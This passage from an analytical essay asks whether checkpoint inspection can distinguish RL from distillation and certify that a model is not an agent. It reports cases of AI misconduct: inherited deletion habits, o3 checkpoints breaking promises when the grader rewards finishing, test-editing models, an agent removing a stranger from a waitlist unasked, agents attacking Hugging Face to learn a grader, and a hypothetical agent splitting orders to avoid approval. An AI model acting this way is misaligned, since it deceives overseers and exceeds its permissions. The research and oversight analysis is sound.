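The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. The argument fails if the two models have different bases, because they then have no common starting point. Filtering the teacher's text also weakens the argument.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether agents can inherit a destructive habit:

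1. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 150 tasks where the correct action was to delete something.
2. This teacher wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion.
4. A fresh copy of the Llama model trained on the remaining plans.
5. The researchers gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action.

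They also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks but with reversible actions instead of deletion, and the other from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The multi-step test let agents investigate before acting.

| Llama 8B model | Destructive choice, single plan | Destructive first choice, multi-step | Something destroyed by the end, multi-step |
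|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that distillation alone can make an agent commit to an action too soon, but this mostly disappeared when the agent could investigate first. The deletion habit persisted, though its strength varied greatly between training seeds. In the single-plan test, students from three seeds made destructive choices 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time.

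The filter may itself have passed on some information about the habit through which tasks it kept, since it retained only 64 to 245 of the deletion-prone teacher's 400 plans and nearly all of the control teachers' plans. But in larger models, the filter kept most plans and the students still picked up the habit.

Evidence for transfer between model families is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher made destructive choices 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2% before distillation. The study has no matching control for Qwen, and distillation from harmless teachers raised the Llama student's rate by 6 to 15 points, so Qwen's increase doesn't show that the habit can pass between models with different bases. DeepSeek's distilled students had different bases from their teacher, so subliminal learning would probably affect them less, though they could still imitate any behavior that appeared in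 the traces.

Dang and colleagues created the habit by fine-tuning and did not study habits that a teacher had learned through RL, such as gaming tests. A student could probably learn to game tests by ordinary imitation. If a coding agent passes a test by editing the test file, a filter that keeps only passing attempts will keep that record, and the student will train on the edit. A developer would need a separate check for cheating to remove such records.

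Hidden traits can also spread through RL. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO, using another language model as the judge, and found that the judge's hidden preference could pass to a student through the scores alone. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in rewards between judges, and they did not detect it when the judge came from a different base model. An unusual habit shared by two models therefore doesn't prove that one trained on the other's text, because one may have graded the other's outputs.

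## What an inspector could conclude from a checkpoint

Most of the evidence above comes from comparing groups of models whose training histories researchers knew. An inspector has one model and must work out how it was trained. How much the inspector can conclude depends on what the developer provides and how often the tests give wrong answers.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Tests it permits | Reasonable conclusion |
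|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Choice of words, variety of solutions and, if the service reports token probabilities, whether certain questions were in the distillation data | Training probably included reasoning text at some stage |
| Final weights only | The same tests, activations and token probabilities for any text, and a search for the source among public checkpoints | Much the same, unless the search finds the source |
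| Final weights and source checkpoint | Length, sparsity and stable rank of the weight delta, leverage, new features, steering, and the change in pass@256 | How much the model changed in total, and which known models it resembles |
| Checkpoints from every stage | All of these tests on each stage separately | Which stages changed the model a lot and which changed it a little |

The final weights are less informative without a source checkpoint, because the inspector cannot measure the delta. But Altaf found that a post-trained model's weights usually have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of its source, so the inspector may be able to find the source by comparing the unknown weights with those of every public model of the same shape. Even DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which moved the weights by 11.9% of their length, would give a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 0.119²) = 0.993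 if the delta was at right angles to the source weights. The search fails if the developer never released the source.

### When RL follows distillation

DeepScaleR shows how much the choice of source matters. Its history runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through trace distillation to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and then through GRPO. The relative update norms of the two stages were 11.94% and 0.0725%. Yu and colleagues do not report the total change from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to DeepScaleR, but it is easy to estimate:

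1. Set the length of the original Qwen weights to 100. The distillation delta then has a length of 11.94.
2. If that delta is at right angles to the original weights, the distilled weights have a length of √(100² + 11.94²) = 100.7.
3. The RL delta is 0.0725% of that, or 0.073.
4. The RL delta is therefore 0.073/11.94 = 0.6% as long as the distillation delta.

If the two deltas are at right angles, RL raises the total length only from 11.9363 to 11.9365. Even if they point in the same or opposite directions, the total stays between 11.86 and 12.01.

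The other measures barely change either. If the two stages changed weights independently of each other, about 2.4% of DeepScaleR's weights would still match the original base, compared with 3.1% after distillation alone. In a blog post, hav4ik calculated that the largest singular value was about 5 for the distillation delta and 0.12 for the RL delta. Adding a matrix can't shift any singular value by more than the added matrix's largest singular value, so RL could shift the distillation delta's singular values by at most 0.12.

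An inspector who could compare DeepScaleR only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would see a large, dense weight change spread over many directions, and would reasonably conclude that DeepScaleR was a distilled model. Distillation does account for most of the change, but the inspector would miss the RL completely.

The inspector could also separate the stages in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the changes from the second stage, RL, would stand out as small, sparse and concentrated in a few directions. hav4ik tested how much of the RL stage's benefit comes from those directions by adding only the strongest ones to the distilled model. The scores are for AIME 2024 with a majority vote of 32 answers.

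| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.7% |
| With the 16 strongest directions | 55.0% |
| With the 64 strongest directions | 61.3% |
| With the 256 strongest directions | 58.8% |
| DeepScaleR | 59.0% |

The altered models also used DeepScaleR's versions of some smaller parts of the network. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the order of the last three rows means little. Still, 64 directions seem enough to keep the gain from RL, much as a few directions kept the gain from on-policy distillation in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

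Yu and colleagues measured stable ranks from 7.1 to 20.3 across their seven on-policy distillation runs and from 12.4 to 17.3 across their three RL runs, so a stable rank in the RL range could also come from on-policy distillation. SFT at a low learning rate can also leave most weights unchanged, and JustRL shows that direct RL can produce a long, dense delta. From the intermediate checkpoint, the inspector could conclude that DeepScaleR had a second, much lighter stage of training, but would need other evidence to identify it as RL.

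An inspector searching for a checkpoint's source should therefore include public chat and reasoning models as well as base models. DeepScaleR is more than 100 times closer to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B than to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so a search that covered both would find the better match.

### Where RL takes place in current models

DeepScaleR has a fairly simple training history by 2026 standards. Many developers now train several specialist models with RL, such as one for maths and one for coding, and then combine them through on-policy distillation, with each specialist as the teacher for its own subject. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models whose developers report some form of on-policy distillation.

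DeepSeek no longer uses the R1 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist model went through SFT and then GRPO. For the final model, on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers "entirely replaced" the RL stage that the previous version had used to combine different tasks. In describing this stage, DeepSeek doesn't say which checkpoint the student started from. If the student started from a specialist, the released model had direct RL earlier in its training, but if it started from a base or SFT model, RL may have influenced it only through its teachers.

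GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was trained directly with RL. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use. Training on one goal after another can erode earlier skills, so the last stage is on-policy distillation with the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. This stage doesn't require comparing answers to the same question, so the group size falls from 32 to 1. An inspector who compared only the last two checkpoints would see the effects of distillation and miss the three stages of RL before it.

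Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash mixes the two methods within a single update. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on answers from in-house specialists, RL to train specialist teachers, and then on-policy distillation. By default, that last stage adds a reward for the outcome to the teacher's signal:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})} + \alpha A$$

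*A* is the advantage from the outcome reward, calculated as in GRPO, for example, and α sets its weight. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, but the answer is wrong and has an advantage of −0.58. With α = 1, the total is ln(0.9/0.5) − 0.58 ≈ 0.59 − 0.58 = +0.01, so the two signals nearly cancel and the token's probability hardly changes. The weight delta combines both signals, and an inspector could not separate them even with intermediate checkpoints.

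An inspector couldn't tell this student from its teachers by their test scores. On AIME 2025, the last stage raised the student's score from 89.3 to 94.1, compared with 93.9 for the best RL-trained teacher. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the student's score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, and the best teacher scored 74.2.

*Kimi K3* (2026), the paper on Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-weight model, highlights RL across general, agentic and coding tasks. Yu and colleagues list the model among those that distil separately trained experts into one. Third-party research notes on *Kimi K3* describe supervised fine-tuning, then nine RL-trained experts divided by subject and reasoning effort, then on-policy distillation. These descriptions do not establish whether the released model was itself trained on any reward.

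Other developers combine the methods in different orders. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes starting from a base model that was already distilled, then applying SFT, on-policy distillation and RL in that order. In *Motif 3* (2026), the student starts from a general SFT model and learns from seven specialists, with rewards turned off during this stage.

| Model | Where RL took place | Final stage | Direct RL on the released model? |
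|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | The model itself | On-policy distillation from its earlier checkpoints | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | The model itself | RL | Yes |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists and, by default, the final stage | On-policy distillation with outcome rewards | Yes, if Xiaomi used the default |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists | On-policy distillation | Depends on the student's starting point |
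| Kimi K3 | Specialists | On-policy distillation | Unclear |
| Motif 3 | Specialists | On-policy distillation without rewards | No |

Developers also use this approach for small models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with about 0.3 billion weights that learned from four RL-trained teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers and gives compounding error as a reason for not simply training on their traces.

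For a model like Motif 3, even checkpoints from every stage would not reveal the RL, because it took place in separate specialist models whose weights were not a starting point for any stage of the released model. The inspector would need the specialists themselves or the developer's training records. The distinction between RL and distillation is also less sharp if a specialist and the student started from the same base model, because the specialist's probabilities can then carry much of the information in its reward (see the earlier derivation of on-policy distillation).

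Low-precision weight formats also make older reference models less useful. DeepSeek trained the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4, which take up much of the model's memory, to work in a 4-bit format that keeps one bit for the fraction, compared with seven in bfloat16. Neighboring values are at least 64 times as far apart as in bfloat16, so a small change to a weight is far less likely to change its 4-bit value. An inspector who compared two checkpoints in this format would probably find few changes after any light stage of training.

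Motif 3's on-policy distillation also used a different optimizer, Muon, which makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. A single Muon step therefore has close to the highest possible stable rank, although the combined change from many steps could still be concentrated in a few directions. Yu and colleagues used a version of Adam in their controlled on-policy distillation runs and left the comparison with Muon to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, a high stable rank in a Muon-trained model would be weak evidence of whether the model learned from a teacher's traces.

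### Error rates and base rates

Even a good test can be wrong about many of the models it flags. Suppose a test detects 95% of models that had direct RL and wrongly flags 5% of those that did not. Both figures are invented. An inspector applies the test to 1,000 models, of which 100 had direct RL:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with direct RL | 95 | 5 |
| 900 models without it | 45 | 855 |
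| Total | 140 | 860 |

Only 95 of the 140 positive results are right, or 68%. Nearly a third of the flagged models had no direct RL, because there were nine times as many chances for a false alarm as for a correct detection. In general, if a share *s* of the models had direct RL, the test detects a share *d* of them and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of positive results that are right is:

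$$\frac{ds}{ds + f(1 - s)}$$

The same test gives quite different results in other populations:

| Models that had direct RL | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 68% |

Nobody knows the true share, and it surely depends on the kind of model. If most current reasoning models had some direct RL, the bottom row applies. The inspector would then learn little from a positive result, because it was already likely. A negative result, which a developer would want as proof that a model had no RL, would be wrong about a third of the time.

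A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. In the example with 100 RL models, the odds of direct RL start at 1 to 9. Each positive result multiplies them by 95/5 = 19, so two positive results give odds of 361 to 9, or a 98% probability. But sparsity, update norm and the share of changes on near-zero weights all depend on how large the training steps were. An SFT model trained with a low learning rate would probably test positive on all three, so together they provide little more evidence than one test. Combining a weight test with an output test makes more sense, although a student's outputs can also inherit signs of RL.

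A search found no published classifier that separates direct RL from distillation and has reported error rates on model families it had not seen. The closest methods detect other things. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the strongest directions of a weight delta to detect behavior that fine-tuning introduced. It detected a median of 100% of uses of hidden triggers and 91.0% of questions about material that a model had been trained to forget, with few false alarms. These rates measure how well it detects particular behaviors, not how well it identifies the training method that produced them.

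*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs only a model's outputs. It samples several answers to a question and measures how similar their reasoning is, because RLVR makes a model's answers to its training questions less varied. An inspector could try this with public question sets that developers often use for RL. If the answers to those questions were much more alike than the answers to similar new ones, direct RL would be a plausible explanation. Before using this to tell direct RL from distillation, researchers would need to check how often distilled models show the same pattern, including those whose teachers trained on the same questions.

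The existing comparisons of weights are too small to establish error rates. Stable rank separated RL from SFT in the study by Yu and colleagues, but the study had only three deltas of each kind. A test that was wrong about 63% of SFT models would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time, so three successes don't rule out a very high error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% would require classifying 59 SFT models without a mistake.

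Those models would also need to come from many families. All three SFT deltas and two of the three RL deltas in the study come from one family, so they give little evidence about how the test would work on a model with a different design or optimizer. Error rates measured on ordinary models might not hold if a developer wanted to mislead an inspector, because the developer could shift many of these statistics.

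## Whether the distinction matters for verifying agency

People who worry about losing control of AI mostly want to know whether a model is an agent. Even if an inspector could reliably tell direct RL from distillation, knowing the training method would settle that question only if models became agents through RL and in no other way.

### Capacity and disposition

For verification, agency can mean choosing actions over many steps for their expected effect on a goal, including in unfamiliar situations. It comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control.

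*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a model has learned to open a door by pressing a green button, and someone rewires the door so that a red button opens it instead. A model that acts in order to open the door would switch to the red button once it learned of the change, while one that only repeats a habit would keep pressing the green one.

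A system can have the capacity for agency without the disposition. Capacity is the ability to pursue a goal through an unfamiliar task when given the goal and the tools. Disposition is the tendency to do so unprompted, or by means the user never approved. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case that involved both. An Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent showed capacity by discovering that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation. It showed a disposition when it tested the flaw, without asking, by removing the person at the front of the queue.

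### The argument for inspecting the training method

The case for caring about the distinction runs as follows:

1. RL on outcomes produces goal-seeking, because it rewards whatever actions bring about the outcome.
2. Copying passes on an agent's behavior but not its goal-seeking.
3. A checkpoint shows whether its developer used RL or copying.
4. An inspector can therefore certify from a checkpoint that a model is not an agent.

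The conclusion depends most on the claim about copying. Even if RL always produced agents, a model never trained with RL could have become an agent in another way, and a certificate that it is not an agent, based on the absence of RL, would then be wrong.

### Whether RL produces goal-seeking

RL searches for behavior that earns more reward, which favors planning in long tasks. The goal a model learns may not be the one its developer intended. In an example that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a game level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

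The most direct evidence from a large language model comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI. They examined four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They wanted to know how far each checkpoint's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to help and one that tries to score well act alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers gave the models false beliefs that separated the two:

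1. They generated thousands of documents, such as invented memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used the style.

The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate the behavior. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *U* the users, the measure is:

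$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, U_f)$$

Here *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, and the logit of a rate *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the result rose from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the two parties were users and OpenAI's leadership, or when either of them was paired with EU law.

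In another test, the model had to choose between honesty and success. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the published rates.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
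|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained by RL on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. For one coding style, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

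Beliefs about a grader can also drive long sequences of actions. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, found a shortcut to the correct answers. They believed the grader would inspect their activity records and reject answers obtained this way, but it checked only the answers. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The incident shows goal-seeking in agents, but it doesn't show that RL caused it.

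The o3 results come from one RL run and mostly short programming tasks. The study also has no comparison checkpoint trained for equally long with SFT, so it can't show that only RL has this effect. A possible mechanism appears in *Physics of RL*, a toy model in which more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model trains in 50 environments, a trick specific to one of them earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 50.

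Long RL on varied tasks is a good reason to suspect goal-seeking, but RL of any kind is not proof of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that RL could select and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four deliberately flawed environments. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), RL that rewarded cheating made models more misaligned on other tests, but training in environments without the loophole reduced the effect. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behavior is acceptable there. The short RL run that Du and colleagues studied mostly taught a small model to format its answers.

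### Whether copying leaves the goal-seeking behind

Students trained to copy agents' records can fail in situations those records don't cover, and some keep using a tool's old name after the tool is renamed. But a student that completes half the tasks its teacher can may simply be a weaker agent.

The obvious objection to relying on this distinction is that a sufficiently good copy of an agent is an agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) partly supports this objection by proving that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The result holds however the agent was trained, so a distilled student that performed this well would have much of the capacity for agency. The theorem doesn't establish which goals the student would pursue unprompted.

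Højmark and colleagues provide evidence about disposition with models they built to check their own method. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to favor the grader's preferences in tasks where the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership had different preferences. They kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the grader were its own goal, and applied SFT. The resulting model acted on new beliefs about the grader in tasks unlike those in its training. When the grader and users disagreed about a coding style, swapping their preferences changed the model's use of that style by 81 percentage points.

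The original model already leaned toward the grader, so SFT may have strengthened an existing tendency. But the same training method produced models that sided with users or with OpenAI's leadership on short Python tasks, although the user version was unreliable on other tests. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so little SFT teaches surface patterns instead of deep preferences. Even so, finding only SFT in these models' final stage would not justify concluding that they have no goals.

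#### Copying the process of learning

Copying can even pass on the ability to learn by trial and error. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a model to predict the actions in records of other agents' reinforcement learning. Each record covered an agent's whole training, from early failures to later successes. The loss was the standard one for imitating actions, but the model's input for each action included earlier attempts and their rewards.

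One task took place in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. The agent started in the center, knew its own position and had 20 steps to find a goal it couldn't see, with a reward only at the goal. If it knew where the goal was, it could get there in at most eight steps. But it could visit at most 21 of the 81 squares in one attempt, so to find the goal it needed to remember where it had already looked.

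After training, the researchers froze the model's weights and put it in rooms with new goals. It explored, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. A harder version with an invisible key and door had 6,561 possible combinations of positions, and the model came close to the best possible performance after training on fewer than 2,000 of them.

| Training records | Behavior with frozen weights |
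|---|---|
| Whole learning histories | Improved by trial and error in every environment |
| Only the actions of fully trained agents | Failed to explore and learn in most environments |

Both models learned purely by copying, so what they learned depended on what the records contained. The model also had to see two to four of its own attempts to learn nearly as well as possible.

The games were small, and developers of language models usually keep only successful traces, which is closer to the bottom row. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary trace distillation teaches a model to learn by trial and error, but it does disprove the general claim that copying can't. The model that learned from whole histories changes its actions when the goal moves, as Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires.

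#### Other ways to acquire goals

On-policy distillation further weakens the claim about copying, because the student optimizes a signal that can encode the teacher's reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two teacher–student pairs. One student's accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points, while the other student collapsed into a narrow set of degenerate behaviors that its teacher's signal happened to favor. No program rewarded either student for correct answers, yet the second exploited a flawed signal much as a model trained by RL might.

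Bengio and colleagues reject the claim because human beings are agents, and a model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people who deceive, seek power and protect themselves. Pre-training could therefore pass on some of this behavior before any RL or distillation.

The claim does hold for some distilled models. One that has learned a narrow set of successful actions may be unable to adapt them. But an inspector would have to test the model's behavior to find that out, and the evidence about its agency would then come from the test rather than the training method.

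### Whether a checkpoint could certify a non-agent

The evidence that a checkpoint reveals its training method is also weak, because the learning rate and other stages of training can obscure the method's effects. If RL was applied only to a separate teacher, no checkpoint of the released model was itself trained with RL.

Even a perfect test of the weights would cover only part of the system. A developer can turn a model into an agent without changing its weights by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model a goal, carries out its suggestions and reports the results back. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this even with a model built to have no goals, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it.

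#### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, the most developed proposal for a non-agentic AI, relies on the model's training history. The model estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of the model's predictions on the world never influence which model the training produces. For example, the model may predict that a forecast would cause a bank run, but training must not favor it for causing or preventing one. This rules out RL that rewards real-world outcomes.

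The design also restricts what the model can learn by imitation. If a company states that its product is safe, the training data records that the company said so, and the model has to infer separately whether the product is safe. A model trained by SFT to reproduce an agent's actions would violate this restriction, even if it had received no direct RL.

The safety argument groups possible models by how well they fit the data. It then limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous one:

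$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can raise that share. In an invented example, if at most one model in a billion were dangerous before training, and training could make such models at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. The 2026 paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure them for a real model, and its guarantee does not cover misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds.

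Verifying this kind of training would require more than a checkpoint. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints that fit the data equally well, releases each for a week and keeps the one whose forecasts led to more sales. That breaks the rule, because real-world consequences determined which model the developer kept. The weights would be identical if a coin toss had picked the same checkpoint, so only a record of the choice could reveal the violation.

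### Three possible rules

A regulator who wanted to limit AI agents could ban direct RL, ban both direct and upstream RL, or test systems regardless of their training.

| Rule | Dangerous systems it could allow | Harmless systems it could forbid | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban direct RL | Students of RL-trained agents, and other models with an agentic scaffold | A maths model trained by RL to give short answers | That no training stage rewarded the released model's own outputs |
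| Ban direct and upstream RL | Models with no RL in their history but an agentic scaffold | The same maths model and its students | The history of every teacher and every source of training text |
| Test behavior | Agents that act differently when tested, or whose abilities the tests fail to bring out | Systems that fail a badly designed test | How the whole system acts in enough different situations |

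A ban on direct RL would be the easiest to evade, because a developer could train a teacher by RL and release a student distilled from it. The regulator would also have to decide whether repeated SFT on a model's own correct answers counts as RL, since the two can amount to the same procedure.

Including upstream RL closes that route but could make the ban far too broad. If any text from an RL-trained model counted, the ban could cover most models trained on recent web pages, since some of those pages contain AI-written answers. An exemption for accidental exposure would need a threshold, and an inspector couldn't measure the amount of exposure from the weights.

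Testing can be applied to agents regardless of how they were trained, but it has serious problems. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, then 500 independent tests have a 61% chance of missing it. Finding at least one case with 95% probability takes about 3,000 tests. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, but OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider testing unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods.

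Testing is still the best of the three for current systems because it examines the behavior that could cause harm. For systems capable enough to recognize and defeat the tests, none of the three would be adequate. Cohen and colleagues would not allow developers to build such agents.

### An agent's student

In an invented example, a company trains a purchasing agent by RL. Orders above $5,000 need a manager's approval, which takes time, and the reward falls with every hour of delay. The agent learns to split an $8,000 order into two orders of $4,000. The company keeps 20,000 successful records, 600 of which contain a split order, and uses them to train a student by SFT. It releases the student without ever mentioning the teacher.

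A ban on direct RL would permit the distilled student. An inspector might correctly conclude that it learned by SFT and still not know whether it avoids approval.

Under a ban that covers upstream RL, the student is illegal, but the inspector may be unable to prove it. If the company claims that its staff wrote the records, the student's weights won't show whether that is true. The student's style might suggest that a model wrote them, but it wouldn't show that the model was trained with RL.

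A behavioral test could find the problem directly. The tester gives the student an $8,000 order, sees it split the order, and then changes the rule so that approval depends on the day's total spending. If the student still places two orders on the same day, it is probably repeating a habit. If it waits until the next day to place the second, it has adapted its plan to keep avoiding approval and is acting as an agent. The company would need to fix either behavior, but the second is more worrying because it could appear in situations nobody has tested.

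But the tester has to think to try a large order. If only 1% of ordinary orders exceed $5,000, a random sample of 100 orders has a 37% chance of containing none that large. A tester who knew that the teacher's reward had penalized delay would probably test approvals first.

### The case for recording the method

The best reason to keep a record of how a model learned is that testers can use a description of the RL tasks, rewards and known loopholes to decide where to look for unwanted goals. The record also matters for student models, since they can inherit habits from a teacher the tester has never seen. It should therefore name every teacher and explain how the developer selected its traces. It should also cover how the developer chose between checkpoints, which testers can't learn from the weights.

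Some tests work much better with access to the training run. Højmark and colleagues needed several checkpoints from o3's RL training to see that the model became more sensitive to the grader, and they suggest that a sudden increase in this sensitivity could give early warning of cheating. Apollo Research argues in a July 2026 note that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of frontier AI safety.

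Inspecting the weights and outputs could then serve as a check on the developer's training record. If a developer declares that a model learned only from human text, but its sentences closely match a particular reasoning model's, the inspector has reason to ask about an undeclared teacher. The available tests are better suited to this more modest use than to certifying that a model is not an agent.

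### What current proposals regulate

Few proposals depend on the training method. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a US bill introduced in September 2026 that has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, without mentioning RL or distillation. The definition includes capabilities that a system "can easily be modified to exhibit", so it could cover a model that becomes dangerous only with a scaffold.

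*Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Cohen and colleagues focus on RL agents, but their concern extends to long-term planning agents in general, and they propose banning any that are sufficiently capable. A student that planned as well as its RL-trained teacher would fall under the same ban.

Scientist AI is a design for developers to follow that restricts the training method, not a rule for inspecting other people's models. Lu and Bengio also don't treat the model's training as enough to make a whole system safe. They would combine it with limits on tools and permissions, independent checks before consequential actions, and monitoring that the agent can't influence.
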